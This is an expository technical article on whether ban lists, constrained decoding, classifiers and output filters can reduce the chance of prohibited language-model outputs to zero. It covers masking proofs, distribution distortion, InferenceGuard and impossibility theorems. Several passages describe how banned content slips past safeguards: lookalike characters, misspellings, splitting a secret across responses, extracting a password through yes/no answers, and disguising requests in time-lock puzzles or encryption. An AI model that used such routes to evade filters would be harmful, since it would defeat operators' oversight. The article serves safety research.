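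Some rules, such as requiring every opening bracket to have a closing one, need more memory than a finite automaton has. Programs enforce these rules with a grammar and an automaton that also keeps a stack of unfinished items, but they choose tokens in the same way.

### Marking the unsafe states

*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes the basic loop. The program looks up which tokens the automaton's current state permits and sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which engineers call masking. Softmax then gives the masked tokens a probability of exactly zero and rescales the others. Finally, the program draws a token and updates the state.

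Blocking only the tokens that complete a banned string may not be enough, because a permitted token can lead to a state in which every next token is banned. The program can find such states before it generates anything:

1. Mark the violation state as unsafe.
2. Mark every state from which all tokens lead to unsafe states.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks no new state.

Since there are finitely many states, this ends. During generation, the program then masks every token that leads to an unsafe state.

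Suppose a model writes only the letters a and b, cannot stop, and must avoid "aa", "aba" and "abb". After "ab", both letters complete a banned string, so the first round marks that state as unsafe. After "a", one letter completes "aa" and the other leads to "ab", so the second round marks that state too. The third round marks no new states, and the only permitted text is b repeated forever. A program that looked only one letter ahead could write "ab" and then have no permitted next letter.

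### Why no violation can occur

The proof is by induction on the number of tokens.

- **Start.** Assume that the automaton's starting state is safe. If it is unsafe, every possible text breaks the rule and the program should not start.
- **Next step.** Suppose the state is safe after t tokens. At least one token then leads to another safe state, because otherwise step 2 would have marked the current state as unsafe. The program gives every token that leads to an unsafe state a probability of zero, so the state after t + 1 tokens is also safe.

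The violation state is unsafe, so the automaton never enters it. The probability of a violation is therefore zero at every step, and because an endless run has countably many steps, it is also zero for the whole run. The proof requires only that the permitted tokens have a positive total probability, so that the program can rescale them. Full support before masking guarantees this.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, the temperature or the prompt. An attacker can make the model give a banned token an enormous score, but the program discards that score. A penalty is much weaker than a ban. Subtracting 50 from a token's score makes it about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable relative to the others. But if every token keeps a positive probability and the context window is finite, an endless run will still contain the banned string with probability one.

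### Banning "ab"

Suppose a model writes the letters a and b with equal probability and never stops. It eventually writes "ab" with probability one, after four letters on average. Banning "ab" reduces that probability to zero.

The ban also changes the rest of the text by making "the last letter is a" an absorbing state. After each a, the program masks b, so the model can only write another a. The model almost surely writes an a at some point, and from then on it writes only a.

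The n + 1 permitted texts of n letters each consist of i letters b followed by n − i letters a, where i ranges from 0 to n. Under masking, each b and the first a have probability 1/2, and every later a is certain. A text with i letters b therefore has probability 2^−(i+1), except for the text with no a, which has probability 2^−n.

The unconstrained model gives every text of n letters the same probability. If one let it write freely and kept only the texts without "ab", each permitted text would have probability 1/(n + 1). Mathematicians call this conditioning on the ban. For n = 3 the two methods give:

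| Text | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| baa | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| bba | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| bbb | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The difference between masking and conditioning grows with the text's length, n. For n = 10, the probability of ten a's is 50% under masking and the probability of ten b's is about 0.1%, while under conditioning each is 9.1%. A very long masked text has only about one b on average before the a's begin, whereas under conditioning the first m letters are all b with probability (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), which approaches one as n grows with m fixed.

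*AdapTrack* (2025) states that a constraint should ideally preserve the ratios between the probabilities of permitted texts. If the model gives one permitted text twice the probability of another, the constrained program should produce it twice as often. Masking changes these ratios because it removes each banned text only at the last step and gives its probability to texts that share its beginning.

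This distortion can matter for safety. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and otherwise starts to comply. When it complies, it writes a banned word with probability 98%, a misspelling of that word with probability 1% and something harmless with probability 1%. Before the ban, the misspelling has a total probability of 0.01%. Masking the banned word leaves the misspelling and the harmless text equally likely, so the misspelling's total probability rises fiftyfold to 0.5%. Conditioning would leave it at about 0.01%, because most of the banned word's probability would go to refusals. If the misspelling is just as harmful as the word, a ban list can remove one prohibited output and make another more likely.

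### Correcting the distortion

The simplest way to condition on a ban is rejection sampling, in which the program generates complete texts until one obeys the rule. In the example, a random text of n letters avoids "ab" with probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ. This is 1.1% for 10 letters, so the program needs about 93 attempts on average, compared with about 10²⁸ for 100 letters.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact rule for sampling one token at a time. The sampler multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to obey the constraint after that token, and then rescales the results. Masking in effect sets c to one whenever it is above zero. In the example with n = 3, the chance of avoiding "ab" is 1/4 if the first letter is a, because both remaining letters must be a, and 3/4 if it is b. The first letter should therefore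 be a with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

To show what happens when a program ignores c, they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it writes about 90% of the time without constraints. They then applied a grammar that permits only 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

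For a neural network, calculating c would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that an exact solution exists for n-gram models, in which each token depends only on the few before it, because one can combine the model with the automaton. This solution applies to the "ab" example, which uses an n-gram model, but not to large language models.

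Park and colleagues therefore estimate c from earlier outputs with a method called ASAp. It starts with plain masking and records how much probability the mask removed along each text. Suppose the first output in the example is "aaa". The mask removed half the probability at the second letter and half at the third, so c is 1/4 after an a. No output has started with b yet, so the estimate of c there is still 1. On the next run, the program writes an a first with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5. If that run produces "baa", the estimate for b falls to 3/4, and the probability of an a first becomes exactly 1/4.

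ASAp needs only two outputs when the vocabulary has two letters. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of outputs before it starts to converge with a real vocabulary, and proposes a faster method. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask in place, so that the model learns to avoid beginnings that the constraint would turn into bad outputs.

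Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead train a small separate model, SHIM, to estimate c. They had a language model write 1,000 texts without constraints and recorded which ones turned out to obey the grammar. SHIM uses these to predict, from the automaton's current state and a candidate token, how likely the finished text is to be valid. They compared three methods on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The KL divergence in the table measures the distance from exact conditioning, and would be zero for a perfect match:

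| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM (simple version) | 0.04 | 2.5 |

ASAp scored poorly partly because it was limited to 100 samples per grammar, when it may need thousands. But more samples would have made it even slower. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output. SHIM's advantage was less consistent on database queries, where plain masking was the most accurate method for one of the four queries tested.

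SHIM and ASAp change only the probabilities of tokens that the mask permits, so the probability of a violation stays at zero even when the estimate of c is bad. The distortion is still an open problem. Sun and Meel (2026) write in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that existing methods for automaton constraints either distort the distribution or are inefficient.

### Speed and compliance

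Plain masking takes little time. Koo and colleagues' program takes at most a few milliseconds to prepare a constraint and a few microseconds per token to apply it. For the more complex grammars of programming languages, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports generation nearly as fast as without constraints. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that prepares such grammars about 18 times faster than earlier methods.

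Constraints can greatly increase compliance. Koo and colleagues asked two small Google models to answer science questions in a fixed format. Constraints raised the share of answers in the right format from 9% to 100% for the smaller model and from 65% to 100% for the larger one. An answer in the right format can still be incorrect.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested ban lists with 194 cards from the Italian edition of the party game Taboo. A player has to describe a word without using a set of related words printed on the card. They compared a request in the prompt with two kinds of constraint. The first masked every token that resembled the stem of a banned word. The second let the model finish each word, checked its stem, and went back if the word was banned. The table shows the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules:

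| Model | Request in the prompt | Masked stems | Check and go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The constrained figures are below 100% almost entirely because the models sometimes used the word they were supposed to describe, and neither constraint blocked that word. A ban blocks only the outputs on its list. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, the request in the prompt worked better overall than the constraints, although a request doesn't make any violation impossible.

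The constraints did not make the descriptions worse. People guessed the word from 38% of the constrained descriptions and 23% of those that relied on a request in the prompt, though with only eight participants, the difference may be partly chance. For human descriptions, the rate was 85% to 95%.

A harder ban can ruin the text. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, asked a small model to do five writing tasks without using a particular vowel, which gave 25 prompts in all. They compared masking and ASAp with their own method, which goes back part of the way when it meets a banned letter and tries again. Four raters scored the quality of the text and whether it respected the spirit of the ban:

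| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Spirit of the ban (1 to 3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Going back part of the way | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The unconstrained model used the forbidden letter every time. ASAp restarted from the beginning after each violation and often produced only a few words before reaching the limit of 2,000 model runs. Going back only part of the way after a violation gave almost normal text for about four times the computation, although it does not reproduce exact conditioning either. Each rater again scored only 25 texts, but the difference between masking and going back part of the way is visible in the texts.

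### How a banned text gets through

When masking banned a letter, the model in Melcer and colleagues' test often kept the word and changed its spelling. With the letter i banned, it gave a tie's measurements in "unches". In other texts it replaced banned letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. The program's guarantee held, because the banned character never appeared, but a reader would still recognise the word.

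An automaton can handle variants that its designer thinks of. If each letter of an eight-letter word has three lookalike forms, the word has 6,561 spellings, but an automaton that treats the three forms as one letter needs only nine states. It misses variants that nobody listed, such as a new abbreviation, a translation or a dot between the letters.

A broad ban also blocks harmless text. On one Taboo card, the banned phrase was "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. Because the phrase contains the common words "per" and "la", the stem rule masked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions. The rule masked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of about 262,000. Banned words can also occur inside harmless ones, as "cat" does in "education".

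Banning a token can also leave other ways to write the same text. If the vocabulary contains "f", "oo" and "foo", a program that bans only the token "foo" still lets the model write "f" and then "oo". A string of ten characters can be divided into tokens in up to 512 ways. Koo and colleagues solve this by letting the automaton process characters. For each candidate token, the program follows the token's characters through the automaton and masks the token if they lead to a violation, so one rule covers every division of the text. Forcing the text into one particular division instead can create a mismatch between tokens and grammar, which *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found can significantly lower accuracy.

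### Dead ends

A program reaches a dead end when no permitted token has a positive probability. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) give an example with GPT-2 in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*. They asked for a number between 0 and 1, allowed only "0." followed by digits, and restricted the model to its 200 most probable tokens at each step. The format has no dead ends, because after any digit the model may write another digit or stop. But after some digits, neither a digit nor the end-of-sequence token was among the top 200, and the program reached a dead end in about 43% of runs.

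The remedy is to apply the same repeated marking to texts. The program masks the token that led to the dead end, which may turn the text before it into a new dead end, and continues until nothing changes. Truncation depends on the whole text, so the program cannot do this in advance for every possible text. Iturbide and colleagues' procedure, safegen, therefore masks tokens during generation. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back one token, permanently masks that token in that context, and carries on. With GPT-2, the probability of reaching a dead end fell towards zero as they repeated the procedure. They prove that removing dead ends keeps every complete text the model could have written, although it changes the probabilities.

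An operator can avoid this problem by applying the ban before truncating. If at least one permitted token has a positive probability, top-k or nucleus sampling will then always keep at least one.

Dead ends are less likely when the model is allowed to stop. In the example that banned "aa", "aba" and "abb", a model that may stop at any time can safely write "a" or "ab" and end there. But truncation may also remove the end-of-sequence token. When Iturbide and colleagues ran a Qwen3 model with its recommended settings on a similar number task, truncation rarely kept that token. Losing it can leave a required format unfinished when the response reaches its maximum length, although it doesn't violate a ban list.

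### Errors in the program

The proof covers the algorithm, but a program may implement it incorrectly. Koo and colleagues report that Outlines, an open-source program for constrained generation, was too strict about how text could be divided into tokens when it enforced grammars. This kind of error blocks permitted text but does not let a violation through. An error that allowed prohibited text would make the probability of a violation positive again, and repeated use could then make a violation almost certain.

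The program must also apply the automaton to everything the ban is supposed to cover. If the automaton resets with each new response, a model can write the first half of a password at the end of one response and the second half at the start of the next. An operator who wants to ban the password from the whole conversation has to carry the automaton's state over from one response to the next.

### Closed lists of approved responses

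A closed list permits only approved responses, so unlike a ban list, it also blocks outputs that nobody thought to forbid. Koo and colleagues include this case as a "multiple choice" constraint. The automaton follows the approved responses character by character, and the program masks every token that would make the output differ from all of them.

If a system can output only responses from an approved list, and none of them is prohibited in any context, the probability of a prohibited output is exactly zero for any number of prompts. New spellings and translations of prohibited text cannot appear, because they are not on the list. A reviewer can also read all of the responses on a list of 200, which is impossible for the texts that a ban list allows.

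The condition "in any context" is strict. It excludes the earlier example, "Yes, you can take both together", which is safe as an answer about library books but not about medicines, unless the system only receives questions about books. "Please ask a pharmacist" is unhelpful in most conversations but hard to make dangerous.

A model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can still reveal a secret. Suppose it has access to a password of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and each truthful answer can halve the number that remain, so a user can find the password with 38 questions. If the prohibited set contains only texts that include the password, the probability of a prohibited output is still zero, even though the user has learned the password. If the set contains every answer that reveals part of the password, then "yes" is prohibited in some contexts and the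 list does not meet the condition.

The distortion is easy to correct when the list is closed. The program can calculate the model's probability for each of the 200 complete responses and draw one in proportion to those probabilities, which is exact conditioning.

Limiting a language model to 200 prepared responses removes most of what makes it useful. A choice among 200 responses carries less than eight bits of information, about as much as two random letters. The model can direct a customer to the right department or choose between prepared answers about opening hours. It can't summarise a document the user has just uploaded, write a program, or mention the customer's order number. An operator can add blanks for names, dates or amounts, but then has to constrain what goes into them, because a field that accepts any valid date also accepts the wrong one.

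An operator can also restrict the form of the output, for example to database queries that only read data. This is stricter than a ban list but looser than a closed list. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that fit the task improved a small model's code more than a large one's. Constraints are easiest to fit to a task that already has a precise format. In open conversation, an operator usually wants to prohibit a meaning, which a list of strings can only approximate.

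## Banning outputs by what they mean

A ban on revealing where a private person lives covers every wording and translation of the address and every set of directions to the door. Since nobody can list all these outputs, Nazeri and colleagues define the prohibited set through an oracle, a procedure that labels any text as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A word list misses new wordings, and human moderators cannot read a billion responses a day, so a large service needs a classifier. Classifiers make mistakes, and whether the risk can be zero depends on which prohibited outputs the classifier lets through.

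### How a classifier changes the wait

Let p be the per-response risk without a classifier, and let β be the fraction of prohibited outputs that the classifier misses, weighted by how often the model writes each one. If the program replaces every blocked response with a fixed refusal, the risk falls from p to βp. If it draws a new response instead, the risk is slightly higher than βp, because the classifier may miss a prohibited output on the new draw.

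With p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻³, the risk is 10⁻⁹, and the average wait grows from a million responses to a billion. A service that gives a billion responses a day would go from about 1,000 prohibited responses a day to about one. But if β stays above zero and the service never stops, it will almost surely give a prohibited response.

The classifier also blocks some harmless responses. If it blocks 1% of them, the same service loses 10 million a day to stop 999 prohibited ones, or about 10,000 harmless responses for each prohibited one.

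A value of β measured on one collection of harmful texts may not apply to another. Suppose 1% of prompts disguise what the user wants, each of these has a risk of 10⁻⁴, and the rest have no risk. The average risk is again 10⁻⁶. If the classifier misses half of the prohibited responses to disguised prompts, the average risk falls only to 5 × 10⁻⁷, even if the classifier missed just one text in 1,000 during testing. A second classifier helps only if it catches outputs the first one misses.

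### Which outputs remain certain

A deterministic classifier always gives the same text the same verdict. It therefore removes some prohibited outputs completely and leaves the others, called the missed set, as likely as before. Other classifiers are random. For example, a language model that samples its verdict with full support has some chance of labelling any text harmless.

Suppose a model can write only three prohibited responses, A, B and C, with a total probability of 10⁻⁶. One classifier always catches A and B but always misses C. Another misses each response at random, one time in 1,000.

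| Response | Probability before filtering | After the deterministic classifier | After the random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| B | 3.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 3.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| C | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |

Both classifiers have β = 10⁻³, and the average wait for a prohibited response is a billion responses with either one. If the service runs forever, all three prohibited responses almost surely appear with the random classifier, but only C does with the deterministic one. If C were the least harmful of the three, the deterministic classifier would be much better despite having the same error rate.

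With a deterministic classifier, the probability-one result applies only to the set of prohibited outputs that the classifier misses. If that set is empty, or if the model cannot produce any output in it, the risk is zero. Testing alone cannot show that the set is empty or that the risk is zero.

### "Almost surely safe" alignment

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a way of choosing tokens that they claim will "almost surely" prevent unsafe responses, not just delay them, without retraining the model. They explain the phrase as "with a probability approaching one", but their proof gives a probability of exactly one.

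They treat writing as a constrained Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which a rule, called the policy, chooses an action at each step, and actions have costs. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A task cost at the end of the response measures how unhelpful the response is. A safety cost, which can arise at any token, measures how harmful the response is. The policy has to minimise the average task cost while keeping the total safety cost within a budget.

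Standard methods limit only the average safety cost. With a budget of 10, a policy meets this limit if 99% of its responses cost nothing and 1% cost 1,000, although one response in 100 is then far over budget. To control every response, Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. If the remaining budget is z and the next token has a safety cost of c, the new value is

z′ = (z − c)/γ

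The discount factor γ, 0.999 in the experiments, makes later costs count slightly less. Without discounting, a starting budget of 10 would stand at 10, 6, 6 and −1 after four successive tokens with costs of 0, 4, 0 and 7. Once the remaining budget z is zero or less, the task cost becomes infinite. Because the theory assumes that safety costs are never negative, z cannot become positive again.

According to the theorem, an optimal policy with a finite average cost stays within the budget with probability one. This is because if an over-budget response had even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability, its infinite cost would make the average infinite.

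The theorem requires that safety costs are non-negative and that some policy has a finite average cost. In practice, the second condition means that every prompt must have at least one response within the budget, such as a refusal. Ji and colleagues also want to optimise using the network's internal vectors instead of the text. This also requires that the costs are bounded and satisfy a continuity condition, and that the vectors contain enough information to determine the costs and the next state.

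The theorem is compatible with full support because it applies to the policy, not the underlying model. The model may give every token a positive probability, but the optimal policy never chooses one that leads to exceeding the budget. The policy works like the mask in the previous section, with the remaining budget in place of the automaton's state.

### From the theorem to a program

InferenceGuard, the program Ji and colleagues built, only approximates the optimal policy. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. For responses of limited length, this change alone would do no harm, because a policy that could compare all possible responses would still avoid the over-budget ones if the penalty outweighed any possible gain in helpfulness.

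The search departs further from the theorem. InferenceGuard draws 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens from the underlying model and extends the best quarter. A small network, the critic, predicts whether a partial response will finish within the budget and how helpful it will be. If no candidate looks acceptable, the program draws a second batch and continues with it even if none of those look acceptable either, so it can return an over-budget response.

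Ji and colleagues sampled the underlying model at a temperature of 1.0 without truncation, so there is generally a positive probability that every candidate is over budget. The optimal policy never exceeds the budget, but on a prompt where all the candidates can be over budget at once, InferenceGuard would eventually exceed the budget with probability one if it answered the prompt over and over forever.

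They tested it on the 3,400 test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with a budget of 10. Alpaca-7B has had no safety training and Beaver-7B-v3 has:

| Underlying model | Within budget, model alone | Within budget, InferenceGuard | Seconds per response, alone | Seconds per response, InferenceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.47% | 91.04% | 1.1 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.89% | 100% | 1.2 | 39 |

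These are large improvements, but about 305 of the 3,400 responses with Alpaca-7B were still over budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, there were no failures in 3,400 responses, so the failure rate is at most about 0.11%, at 95% confidence.

The failures with Alpaca-7B are probably concentrated on certain prompts. If each of 128 complete responses independently had the average 70.5% chance of being over budget, the probability that all of them were over budget would be only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. No response could exceed the budget if the program returned a fixed, within-budget refusal whenever every candidate was over budget.

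Even then, the guarantee would cover only what the cost function measures. A harmful response that the function scores as low-cost is within the budget, and so belongs to the missed set. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to score the results, so the 100% does not show that people would judge all the responses harmless. The search may even favour harmful responses that the cost model misses, because they can score as both helpful and low-cost.

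The cost model also seems to violate an assumption of the theorem, because some of its scores must have been negative. The average safety costs with InferenceGuard were −1.01 for Alpaca-7B and −2.94 for Beaver-7B-v3. Unless the program raises negative scores to zero, a harmless passage can restore budget that a harmful one has used. Ji and colleagues leave attacks with jailbreak prompts to future work.

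### Harmless answers that add up to a prohibited one

Even a classifier that judges every single response correctly can allow several responses that together reveal prohibited information. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, as in the password example in the previous section, so thirty answers can identify one statement among 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If the statements are possible home addresses, a user could learn where someone lives without the model writing an address.

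*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) generalises this argument. Every complex text consists of simpler parts, and a useful model must be allowed to write most of them. A user can request the parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, so a filter that checks one response at a time never checks the assembled text. In the worst case, two permitted responses are enough, because they can stand for 0 and 1 and convey any text one bit at a time. By this argument, a filter on outputs alone can rule out every combination only if it permits a single response.

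The user needs to know which parts of a prohibited output to ask for and how to combine them. A user who asks for single letters must already know the text to choose them, so the model's replies reveal nothing. Yes-or-no answers reveal something only if the model knows the truth and reports it. If each answer is independently correct with probability 95%, thirty answers are all correct with probability 21%, although repeating questions can reduce the errors. A filter on prompts may also detect what the user is trying to find out.

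To prohibit combinations of responses, a designer has to define the prohibited set over everything a user can collect, including responses from separate conversations. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) works out how strict the limits on single responses would have to be. It measures leakage by how much the responses raise a user's confidence in a prohibited answer. If each response leaks at most ε on average, k responses leak at most kε, plus a term for the dependence between responses. This term is zero in some cases, such as when the responses are independent given what the user believed beforehand.

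In those cases, keeping the total leakage of 1,000 responses below 1 unit requires ε = 0.001. The program can achieve this by returning the real response only some of the time and an empty one otherwise, an approach adapted from a method for protecting privacy in surveys. If a real response can leak up to 0.1 units, the program can return only one in 100, and its usefulness falls by a factor of 100. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method with such a leakage limit restricts how much honest users can learn.

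If the number of responses is unlimited, the limits on single responses must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, as the hazards do in a process that may never fail. If the limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then by the twentieth response the program in the example could return a real response only about once in 100,000 times.

### Whether a program can judge meaning

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) also ask whether a filter can classify even a single output by its meaning. They call rules about strings syntactic and rules about meaning semantic, and give two arguments that semantic rules are impossible to enforce exactly.

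One argument concerns outputs that are computer code. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a program searches for an odd perfect number and deletes the user's files if it finds one. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. To classify this program correctly, a filter would have to settle that question.

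Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output length, but argue that judging what a program does is hard in practice too, as the history of virus detection shows. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it cannot prove harmless, including many harmless ones.

The other argument applies to outputs of limited length. An encrypted prohibited text has the same meaning as the original for a reader who can decrypt it, so a semantic rule should prohibit both. For any prohibited text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second. A filter that has only the output, and no information about which codes the user knows, must therefore prohibit the permitted text as well, so it must permit either everything or nothing.

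This proof assumes that the model can apply any code that the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models make mistakes with such instructions, although access to other software may correct those mistakes. The proof also allows codes that would be useless in practice. If a code turns "Good morning" into one particular prohibited text, the user must already have that text to write the code. General-purpose encryption does not have this problem, but its output usually looks like nonsense, which a filter can block. The result does not apply to a filter that sees both the prompt and the output.

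Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat prohibited outputs as a computer security problem. They recommend measures such as monitoring users and controlling which data and tools a model can access. These reduce the damage without anyone having to judge every text perfectly.

### How much computation a filter needs

Even if a correct judgement is possible in principle, it may take too long. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits of this kind. Its main result, on filters that read the prompt before the model does, relies on time-lock puzzles. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

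Suppose a prompt looks ordinary but hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the request. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of disguised prompts such that the model follows the hidden requests, but no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the disguised prompts from the innocent ones. If such a filter accepts 99% of the innocent prompts, it must also accept very nearly 99% of the disguised ones.

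The condition on speed is essential. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) likewise state that the filter must use substantially less computation than the model it guards. An operator could use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that the operator would then have to make the filter itself safe, and could use it in place of the model. They also prove versions of the result that cover slower filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through cryptographic keys.

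Ball and colleagues prove that, for filters that read the output, every model has a counterpart that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Harm is defined here by a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to. The measure represents harm that becomes apparent only when someone acts on the output, as with a business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the result does not apply to a ban on a known password.

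They also concede that the models in their proofs are contrived. In defence of such proofs, they cite the theft in 2016 of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The thief exploited a weakness that had seemed equally artificial. This is a good reason to take the results seriously, but the theorems show only that unfilterable models exist, not that any model in use is one. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore an overstatement. The theorem about prompts also requires a filter that accepts most innocent prompts, so it does not rule out a filter that eliminates the risk by rejecting too many innocent prompts to be useful.

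### What a designer must prove

A filter reduces the risk to zero if it is sound, meaning that it never passes a prohibited output, no matter how many permitted ones it wrongly blocks. A policy is undecidable if no program can classify every output correctly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that every sound filter for such a policy blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. If a sound filter blocked only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it classify every output correctly, which is impossible.

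A filter may block important outputs. For example, one that blocks every mention of drug doses also blocks warnings about overdoses. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* therefore distinguishes compliance with a policy from overall safety. It leaves open whether a sound filter could always pass, for each important need, at least one output that meets it.

Adding computation to an unsound filter delays a prohibited output but does not prevent it. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) studied models whose safety training keeps every output of the original model possible, combined with filters that have limited computing power. More filtering reduced the estimated rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. An experiment cannot show that no filter would do better, but this result is what one would expect if some harmful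 outputs got past the filters even with the added computation.

The restrictions compare as follows for a system that runs forever:

| Restriction | Probability of ever producing a prohibited output |
|---|---|
| Safety training that keeps full support | One, after a longer wait |
| Classifier with a reachable missed set | One, after a longer wait |
| Sound filter with a permitted fallback | Zero |
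| Exact ban on listed strings | Zero for those strings only |
| Closed list of responses that are safe in every context | Zero for single responses, but combinations may reveal more |
| One fixed, harmless response | Zero, including combinations |

The probabilities of one assume that the risk per response does not shrink too fast. To claim a probability of zero, a designer has to prove four things:

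1. **The definition covers the harm.** The prohibited set includes everything that the designer wants to prevent. If this includes what users can piece together, the set must contain series of responses as well as single ones.
2. **The filter is sound.** It blocks every prohibited output that the model can produce, and not just those in a test.
3. **No output bypasses the filter.** This includes partial responses that users see while the model is still writing, and messages that an agent sends through its tools.
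4. **The fallback is permitted.** If the filter blocks every candidate, the program returns something that is outside the prohibited set in every context.

A designer can use a finite automaton to prove all four for a ban on a password. The first two are the obstacle when the ban is on harmful advice, because nobody has a complete definition of harmful advice to prove a filter sound against. The designer can still estimate p and β and report how long the wait is likely to be.
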